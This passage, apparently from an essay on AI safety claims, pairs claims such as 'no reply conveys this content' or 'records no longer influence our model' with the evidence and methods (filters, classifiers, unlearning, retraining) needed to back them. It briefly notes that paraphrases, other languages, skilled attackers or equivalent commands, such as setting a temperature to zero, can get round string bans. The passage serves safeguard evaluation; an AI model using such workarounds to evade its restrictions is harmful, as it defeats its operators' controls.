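|---|---|---|
| This string never appears in our replies | proof that a program checks all text before release, and tests with variants of the string | a filter on the finished characters |
| Our model rarely uses this word | counts that include inflections, other spellings and other languages | token bans, backtracking, training against the word |
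| Ordinary users rarely get this content | questions in other wordings, forms and languages, with answers judged by meaning | classifiers, refusal training, unlearning |
| Determined users rarely get this content | attacks by skilled people, with their time and success rate, repeated after each change | classifiers that read prompt and reply, combined with other safeguards |
| No reply can ever convey this content | none is sufficient for free text | a fixed list of approved replies, with limits on what they can convey together |
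| These records no longer influence our model | comparison with a retrained model, including skills the records may have taught | retraining, or retraining the affected parts |
| Nobody can recover this content from our model | the comparison above, plus probes and relearning, and evidence that the remaining data doesn't imply the content | filtering or retraining, for content that can't be inferred |

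For claims about languages, the developer should measure residual access. Otherwise, a model that never knew a fact in Swahili would count as having forgotten it.

A string ban is enough when the harm comes from the string itself. A company may want to keep a slur out of messages to customers, or a rival's trademark out of an advertisement, and a paraphrase solves the problem. A ban is less clearly enough for the violinist's number. It prevents the chatbot from printing the number by accident, but a user who is looking for the number will accept it in any form.

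String rules can also work when a program reads the model's output. Suppose a model controls a heating system that accepts four commands. The system can't reverse a private recoding, so the argument about the weather forecast doesn't apply. Blocking "OFF" will stop the model from turning off the heating, unless another command has the same effect, such as setting the temperature to zero.
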